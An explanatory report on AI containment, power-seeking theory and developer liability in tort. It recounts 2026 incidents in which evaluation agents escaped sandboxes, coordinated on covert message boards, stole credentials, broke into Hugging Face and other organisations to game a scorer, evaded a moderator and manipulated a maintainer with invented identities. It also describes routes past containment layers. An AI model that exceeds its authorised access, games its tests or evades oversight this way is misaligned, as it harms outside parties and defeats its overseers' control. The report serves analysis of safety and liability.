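# Containment standards for AI systems and developer liability when weak containment lets an AI gain power

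## Containment, power-seeking and liability: the basic ideas

Containment, in AI safety, is the set of technical and organisational barriers that limit what an AI system can reach, change or acquire. A barrier can be a network with no route to the internet, a password the system does not have, or a rule that a person must approve every payment. Developers rely on such barriers because nobody can yet guarantee how a highly capable model will behave in every situation. Sometimes the barriers are too weak, and a system gets into computers, accounts or data that belong to someone else. In the United States, England and other common-law countries, who pays for any resulting harm depends mostly on tort law, the rules under which an injured person can claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible for the injury.

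### Agents, sandboxes and evaluations

A language model on its own produces text. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to complete a task over many steps, for example by running commands, opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. Containment matters largely because nobody reads each step before it takes effect.

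A *sandbox* is a computing environment, wholly or partly isolated from other systems, in which an AI system runs. Partial isolation is common because a fully sealed agent is often not much use. A coding agent, for example, has to download software packages, so its sandbox needs a connection to at least one outside server. How well the sandbox isolates the agent then depends on what else it can reach through that connection. Other forms of containment include spending limits, monitoring and staff rules about who may switch on network access.

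An *evaluation* is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Evaluators often switch some safeguards off, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to attempt the task. During such a test, the model's trained restraint is at its lowest, so containment depends entirely on the sandbox.

A *containment failure* is an event in which an AI system reaches something its operator meant to keep out of its reach. It makes no difference to the definition whether the system broke a barrier or found one missing. An agent that exploits an unknown software flaw has escaped, and so has an agent that uses a connection somebody forgot to close. (The forgotten connection is less impressive technically and will often look worse in court.)

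Some writers use "containment" to mean emergency response instead. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses it to mean stopping an incident already under way by cutting off the data centres, networks or electricity the system depends on. In this report, it means barriers that are in place before anything goes wrong.

### Power-seeking as behaviour

An AI system seeks power when it tries to gain or keep access, resources or influence beyond what its operator authorised, whatever the motive. The power it seeks can be as small as one extra login credential.

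The usual definition of power-seeking in the literature is narrower. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) limits it to active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways the designers did not intend, that arise from problems with the system's objectives. Carlsmith's examples include breaking out of a contained environment, obtaining more computing resources, making backup copies and resisting shutdown. The definition would not cover an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. That system does harm, perhaps a lot, but it is not trying to gain anything new and does not resist correction.

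The requirement about objectives suits Carlsmith's purpose of estimating the risk of a catastrophe, but it is hard to apply in a courtroom or a test laboratory, because somebody would have to establish why the model acted as it did. The behavioural definition requires only evidence of what the agent did, which a log of its commands can provide. However, it also covers agents that merely misread their instructions, such as one that uses a password from a stray file after mistaking the file for part of the assignment.

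Quite different motives can produce the same log entry. A system might pursue power for its own sake, perhaps because, as Carlsmith notes, gaining power went along with good performance during training. Or an agent with an ordinary task, such as repairing a program, might try to get the password to a locked server because the server holds a file it needs. That agent would have left the server alone if the file had been somewhere else.

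Containment can treat these cases alike, since a firewall blocks unapproved traffic whatever the AI's motive. Tort law mostly can too, because the defendant is a company and the court looks at what the company did, knew and could have foreseen. But the AI's motive does affect what the company could have foreseen. If power-seeking serves the task, a developer can often predict it by checking the task for a hard goal, an obstacle, and something useful beyond that obstacle.

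### Why power is useful for almost any goal

The argument that capable systems will tend to seek power does not depend on malice or ambition. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include self-protection and the acquisition of resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates the idea with a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. Even this aim gives the robot a reason to avoid being unplugged, since it would then win no games, and to acquire more computing power, since that would help it win more.

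Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard name and form, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some things raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The thesis applies even to an agent that doesn't care about its own survival, as long as it has a goal that extends into the future and a reason to be around to work on it. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one serves most people's goals.

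Bostrom allows that agents with no easy way of acquiring resources may find it not worth the effort. A containment barrier can therefore work without being unbreakable, if getting around it is harder than doing the task in the straightforward way.

Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical claim about a wide variety of systems, which could prove false for some of them. In an early illustration, OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned reward for touching the objects, but both learned to take control of them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. This is a toy case, and the designers had done nothing to discourage such behaviour, but it shows that training can lead AI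 players to take control of resources without being asked to.

### A small example, and the theorem behind it

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads only to shutdown. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any one of three other outcomes, A, B or C. We don't know what the agent prefers, so we treat all 24 rankings of the four outcomes as equally likely. Shutdown comes first in six of them, and A, B or C does in the other eighteen. Going right is therefore best three times in four, even though we never assumed that the agent wants power. With 99 outcomes behind the right door, the figure would be 99 in 100.

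Swapping outcomes gives the same count. If a ranking puts shutdown first, swapping shutdown with A, B or C produces a ranking that favours the right door. Each ranking that favours shutdown therefore has three such counterparts.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general proof. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as

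POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the agent's current state, and *V*\* is the largest total reward it could collect from there onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the current state, which the agent did not choose, and the fraction at the front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is then the agent's average ability to get whatever it might turn out to want. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, a state with a free choice between two lasting outcomes has power 2/3, and the room with three outcomes has power 3/4.

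Turner and colleagues proved that if one option makes available everything another does, up to a relabelling of states, plus more, the wider option tends to be optimal. Here "tends" means that, for any reward function, across all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, the wider option is strictly better at least as often as the narrower one. Shutdown is the narrowest option because nothing follows it. In their Pac-Man example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though the great majority look nothing like the game's real score.

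### The main objection: trained models are not random planners

The theorem covers *optimal* policies, which always make the best possible choice for their rewards. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers do not pick reward functions at random. Turner and Tadepalli partly addressed these limits in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* by extending the result to a range of other decision rules, including some that learn from experience. The extended result still relies on counting, which is the part critics have criticized most.

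Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that power would help agents achieve many goals, and that agents will pursue it. The first does not establish the second. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Thorstad also argues that being able to swap an agent's preferences for harmful ones does not show that the harmful ones are likely. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values describes a person who prefers robbery, but it does not follow that the helper only narrowly avoided becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of possible criminal preferences without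 making any of them more likely.

Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents should then go to Dreamland and stay there. If they would, designers have an easy way to prevent power-seeking. But if agents would avoid Dreamland because any sensible agent sees that it amounts to shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

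This is a good objection to predicting behaviour from a count, but it leaves open what training does instead. Thorstad's evidence on that point is thin: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, declined in conversation to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. What a model writes when asked about a plan may differ from what an agent does in the middle of a task. Training can also encourage power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that power-seeking often produces useful results, which earn reward, so penalising the visible cases could teach a model to seek power discreetly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence claim but concludes that it may predict little unless one knows something about the agent's goals, and that it predicts more for agents within reach of near-absolute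 power.

Courts can decide liability without settling much of this dispute. Thorstad challenges the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, but a lawsuit needs only one agent whose unauthorised step injures one person. The containment failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that this can happen. Developers can still use the theory to anticipate where the next failure will occur.

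### Tort law in brief

Suppose a developer tests an agent in a sandbox with misconfigured network settings. While working on its test task, the agent gets into a parcel company's server and deletes part of the delivery schedule, and deliveries stop for two days. The parcel company is a *third party* because it never had a contract with the developer. It therefore cannot sue for breach of contract, so it sues in tort.

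The ordinary claim is *negligence*, which means carelessness that causes harm. The parcel company has to prove four things, each on the balance of probabilities:

- **Duty.** The developer owed the parcel company an obligation to take care. Courts look largely at whether harm to someone in its position was foreseeable, though they are more reluctant where the loss is purely financial.
- **Breach.** The developer fell below the *standard of care*, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable company in its position. It matters here whether the developer had *notice*, meaning information that told it, or should have told it, that the danger existed.
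- **Causation.** The deletion would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible, even though the agent's own actions came in between.
- **Damage.** The company suffered a loss that the law compensates, such as repair costs or lost business.

A claim must succeed on all of these. A developer that took every reasonable precaution is therefore not liable in negligence if harm happens anyway, and the parcel company bears the loss.

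*Strict liability* is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. In the textbook case, a contractor's explosives throw rock through a neighbour's roof, and American courts will generally make the contractor pay, however carefully the crew worked. The neighbour still has to prove causation and damage. In an AI case, the quality of the containment is usually the central issue under negligence, but it is largely irrelevant under strict liability, where the parties argue instead about whether the strict rule applies to running an AI agent at all.

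Civil-law countries such as France and Germany organise liability law differently, through their codes, but they also distinguish liability for fault from liability without fault.

### From tendency to harm: a chain of four links

A case like the parcel company's requires four things: a tendency to seek power, the ability to act on it, a gap in containment, and harm to a third party. Bengio and colleagues use a similar framework for far more extreme scenarios, in which regaining control would require enormous sacrifices, if it were possible at all. They name capability, propensity and an enabling environment as the necessary factors. They divide the environment into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do.

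| Link | Where engineering acts | Where law acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to seek power | Training, choice of tasks and rewards, behavioural tests | Notice: a developer that saw the tendency in tests can hardly call the harm unforeseeable |
| Ability to act on it | Choice of model, tools and skills | Statutory duties that apply only to the most capable models |
| Opening left by containment | Sandboxes, permissions, monitoring | Breach: whether the barriers were reasonable |
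| Harm to a third party | Fast shutdown, repair, warning those affected | Causation, damage and compensation |

An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose a developer runs an agent a million times, and in one run in a hundred it tries to get access it should not have. In half of those 10,000 runs, it is skilled enough to succeed if containment has an opening, which leaves 5,000. One in fifty of these finds an opening, leaving 100 escapes, and one escape in ten injures an outsider. Ten outsiders are therefore injured, even though the agent showed no such tendency in 99% of runs. Halving either the openings or the tendency would halve the injuries.

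The links are not independent, though, because whether a flaw in the sandbox gives a system a way out depends on whether the system is able to use it. Suppose a new model has the skill every time and finds a way out in one attempt in ten. The same million runs now injure 100 outsiders, even though the tendency and the sandbox have not changed. Barriers that were adequate for last year's model can therefore be inadequate for this year's.

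Engineers can work on every link in the chain from weak containment to injury before anything happens. Tort law gives a claim only after someone is injured, and it influences the earlier links because developers expect to have to pay. If an AI escapes but injures nobody, usually nobody has a claim in negligence, however poor the containment was. Regulators, business partners with a contract to enforce, and the developer's own staff are left to act on the escape.

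## The containment failures disclosed in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents in their tests had acted against real computers or people outside the tests. In September, independent researchers traced another episode, on a German website, to OpenAI. All of these agents were in training or evaluation, not in products that customers were using.

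Most of the known facts come from the organisations that ran the agents, which are also the most likely defendants. The main outside check covers only OpenAI's best-known case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying what the agents did and wrote, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They were not paid, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text.

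### OpenAI: the warnings, May 8 to July 7

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, as is common in evaluations. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it was connected to an internal server that supplied software packages and could reach the internet.

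The incident began two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report on it, published in August, describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on May 8. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package server, which was meant for downloading software. On May 12, another agent with a missing file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had a copy. The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own, turning the server into a message board. By May 26, agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

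On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, so it continued.

Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents made the server fail. Responders investigating on July 5 found an administrator-level compromise, including a user account the agents had created for themselves. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, which wiped the message board. It also revoked the agents' shared login and fixed the flaw it knew about. It restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

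OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. That may well be true, but one team had seen the board in late May and the responders had seen it again on June 27, so the company had the information before the restart and had not passed it to the people who needed it. OpenAI accepts that it missed chances to act earlier. Its technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have", which is the wording a claimant's lawyer would quote.

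### OpenAI: the break-in, July 8 to 21

By July 8, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw in the rebuilt server and set up a new message board. On July 9 they took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service. They also began storing data in a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

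Early on July 11 the agents extracted credentials from Hugging Face's production systems, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. By the end of July 13 they had run code on 41 of the company's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They copied some private test data into public datasets. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on July 13.

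Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 that took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a version with more safeguards.

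Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert went off about OpenAI's own network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. While investigating that alert on July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had replaced after the attack. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and publicly disclosed its part in the attack on July 21.

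OpenAI therefore did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into another company, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate about the July 19 alert but gives little idea of the order of events. OpenAI also described the main model at first as "pre-release". In an update a week later, it called the model a research prototype that it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read.

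OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied it to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight by then, so the estimate is a better guide to the present system than to what the June version would have caught. The gap in coverage was still OpenAI's own choice and did not depend on any unknown software flaw.

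### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI first said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face to steal the solutions. The later investigation found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

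OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. They used each agent's written reasoning to classify its reasons for joining, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
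|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Even if any row were off by ten or fifteen agents, the scorer would still be a much more common reason for joining than credentials.

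Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the failures. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The test's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30 to 40%, because they counted tasks that nobody can solve using the intended flaw. A model may sometimes reach the right answer to such a task by another route. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to end up on the message board.

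OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It found that training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and earned a reward for the result. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more frequent during at least one training run that contributed to the research model.

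OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. Impossible tasks made up at least a fifth of the test, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The combination may have been rare, but all three had already occurred together in the ExploitGym run of late June.

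The agents understood where the limits were. Their instructions told them to use only one specified flaw in each target, and many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

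### Anthropic: a connection nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by July 24 had found three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, versions of the company's model Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

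All six runs were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected and neither company knew. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. Unlike the agents in OpenAI's case, these agents had no barrier to defeat. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

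The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, was attacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated company and found the real website instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop.

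Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it in a public registry that programmers download from. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

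The newest of the three, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped the attack.

Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three incidents are not an experiment. The models faced different tasks and clues, and even the best-behaved one first broke into a company. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and reports seeing no model pursue a goal of its own. It adds that when a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. Anthropic's description of the four Opus runs supports this explanation for two of them. For the other two, Anthropic says only that the model recognised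 a real system and continued.

After a later, much larger search, Anthropic changed the count to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no other case as severe.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

The next disclosure came from researchers rather than a developer. In early September, Reuters reported that a group searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a community-edited German-language site for programmers. The Brussels Times describes the agents as OpenAI's, with permission to read the site but not to post on it, and puts the number of messages at about 18,000. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), the 18,000 figure covers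 all the sites the researchers examined and includes roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits.

The agents were doing timed research tasks on the web and used the wiki to pass information to one another. The activity began in May. According to a timeline by the blogger Simon Willison, it stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, and a last burst of edits followed on July 1 and 2.

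Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had not told the public about any of this. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. The two groups of agents may well have been unconnected, but both were working for OpenAI when they turned a shared website or server into an unauthorised message board, in overlapping weeks. If OpenAI knew about the wiki in June, as Willison's guess about the shutdown implies, it had one more reason to expect such behaviour when it restarted ExploitGym in July.

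There may be more cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by September 10 volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Much of this is unconfirmed, and nobody has linked most of the sites to a particular company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The Brussels Times reports that the European Commission is looking into that case. It also mentions similar incidents at the Chinese company Alibaba but gives no details.

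### The UK test: internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge using seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

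In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm. AISI attributes this partly to human vigilance and says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

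AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise distinguishes Anthropic's accidental internet access from AISI's deliberate access. AISI's case is borderline under the definition of a containment failure used here. The agents reached people whom AISI had never intended them to approach, but they did not reach any network that AISI had meant to close to them. AISI had not blocked this contact because it expected the models' training to prevent it. AISI concedes that it had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

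### Were the agents seeking power?

By the behavioural definition, the agents sought power in all of these cases. OpenAI's agents took administrator rights and other people's credentials, and they regained access after losing it. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to make themselves administrators again.

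The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in other cases. On June 19, the agents on the German wiki noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. In the UK test, an agent left instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. In the Anthropic case, Mythos 5 needed an account at the software registry to publish its package. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. When the model couldn't find a free number, it tried several ways of getting money to buy one. They all failed, and it eventually found an email provider that would accept it. Nobody had given the model a goal that involved money, but four steps into a hacking exercise it was trying to get some. This is very close to the mechanism Omohundro and Bostrom described.

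The same applies to Anthropic's agents, even though their instructions were to break into something. Anthropic had no right to authorise attacks on three organisations that knew nothing about the test, and it had not meant to. The agents' belief that they had permission affects how to judge the models, but it doesn't change what they took.

The cases differ under Carlsmith's narrower definition, which includes a requirement about objectives. OpenAI's agents fit it fairly well, because they knew the attack was out of bounds and their training had rewarded similar cheating. The Anthropic incidents mostly do not fit, because a false belief about their surroundings explains much of what the models did. That explanation is weakest for the Opus runs. In August, AISI could not say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional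 scenario.

Almost all the agents in the Hugging Face sample were looking for information about a scorer, and activity around the attack declined partly because the stolen data proved useless for fooling it. None of this amounts to wanting power for its own sake, but there is some evidence of broader aims. Two-thirds of the sample showed an interest in credentials or infrastructure in general. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". An agent that gathers access in case it proves useful later is harder to predict than one that needs a particular file.

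*The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that people miss the point when they describe the event as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue. That seems right for OpenAI's agents. They attacked only because they were trying to pass a test, but that doesn't change the fact that they controlled Hugging Face's servers.

It remains uncertain how common such behaviour is, and the available percentages are easy to misuse. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack spread, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, but agents usually found the board because they were stuck and already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. In the UK test, where all runs had open internet access, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about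 one in five) involved unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 is much lower, but its post does not state how many of the 141,006 had a live connection, so the figure cannot show how often Claude attacks real systems when it is able to.

The circumstances of these failures are more informative than their rates. Most match the warning signs already described: a hard goal, an obstacle and something useful beyond it. ExploitGym contained tasks that no model had solved, and two of the three Anthropic incidents began when Claude could not reach its simulated target. In some of the UK runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Removing such obstacles would not be enough, because in other UK runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still targeted outside parties.

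## What containment must prevent, and the layers that do it

The agents in the 2026 incidents took whatever helped with their tasks, such as logins, servers, storage space and other agents' notes. Containment has to deny an AI system several kinds of power, and a barrier against one often doesn't block another. For example, a firewall won't stop an agent from reading a password file inside its sandbox.

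| Kind of power | What an agent could do with it | What denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Network reach | Contact outside systems, fetch answers, send data out | Blocking all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations |
| Credentials and privileges | Enter systems under someone else's name or change their settings | Separate, short-lived logins with minimal rights |
| Computing power and money | Run more agents, train a new model, buy services | Quotas, spending limits, human approval of payments |
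| Copies of itself | Keep running after its operator shuts it down | Guarding the files that make up the model |
| Lasting footholds | Come back after a restart | Wiping and rebuilding the environment after each run |
| Coordination with other agents | Pool discoveries and divide the work | Leaving agents no shared place to write |
| Influence over people | Get someone to open a barrier | Limits on whom it can contact, and review of its messages |

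In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for American policymakers, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also recommend that Congress ask developers how often agents have disabled monitoring or changed their own permissions. An agent that can do either has power over its own containment, and can then pursue everything else in the table.

Footholds are easy to underestimate. OpenAI reports that on July 20 its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. An agent can also persist after its run ends, without copying the model, if it leaves notes and keys that a later agent can use. This happened at OpenAI on July 19, and the later agents were running on a different model.

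Researchers drew up much of this list ten years earlier. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered how to test an artificial general intelligence, an AI roughly as capable as a person at most tasks, before anyone knew whether it was safe. They expected that a system that knew it was being tested would probably want to pass, and would want to control the test environment to gain information and leverage. They therefore asked for records the system could not alter, automatic "tripwires" to halt it, and hardware that staff could restore to a clean state after every test. They also wanted to prevent simultaneous experiments from communicating, a requirement that OpenAI's evaluations failed about 70,000 times in July 2026.

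Babcock and colleagues also classified containment by how much it hinders research. "Light" measures are no more trouble than using a software library, "medium" ones noticeably slow or complicate the work, and "heavy" ones severely limit what researchers can do with the system. They thought research in 2016 needed only light measures. Most of the layers below are medium, and a few are heavy.

### Isolation, network limits and permissions

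The innermost layer is the environment in which the agent's commands run. Developers often use a *container*, which keeps programs apart but has them share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel can give one program control of the whole machine. As iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* puts it, "Containers don't contain". On July 19, OpenAI's agents escaped a container through a kernel flaw that was already public.

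The next day OpenAI began requiring all work on its research sandbox service to run in small *virtual machines*. A virtual machine gives the agent its own operating system on simulated hardware, so it shares much less with the host. OpenAI now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted model code. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, and it has unreleased models look for ways out so that staff can close them.

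Isolation holds only if the isolating software has no flaw the agent can find. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy searched a public database of software flaws for *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). Every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product they checked had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. Virtual machines also use extra computing power, and the same researchers noted in 2016 that such machines worked awkwardly with graphics processors, the chips most AI runs on.

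Network limits determine what an agent can reach once it controls its machine. In July, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach services that had one. OpenAI now bars both direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, and enforces the ban with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster of machines. It has also added controls to prevent agents from changing their own network boundaries, because on July 19 agents created gateways that may have exposed part of its research infrastructure to incoming internet traffic.

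Anthropic had set its own clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April 2026. But it acknowledges that the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, where its incidents happened. It now asks outside testers to allow only one connection, to the model, and to check this setting before every evaluation.

A rule of this kind works only if somebody knows every route out, and in Anthropic's incidents nobody did. Even a service meant to fetch web pages can be used to send messages out. On May 26, OpenAI's agents used a controlled web-access service and logins they had found online to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting platform, then ran a web search through it. OpenAI still lets some high-risk work use a service that supplies cached web content, so it matters a lot whether an agent can send anything out through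 that service. If the developer closes every route, the agent is less useful, and the evaluation may be a poor guide to what the model would do with a connection.

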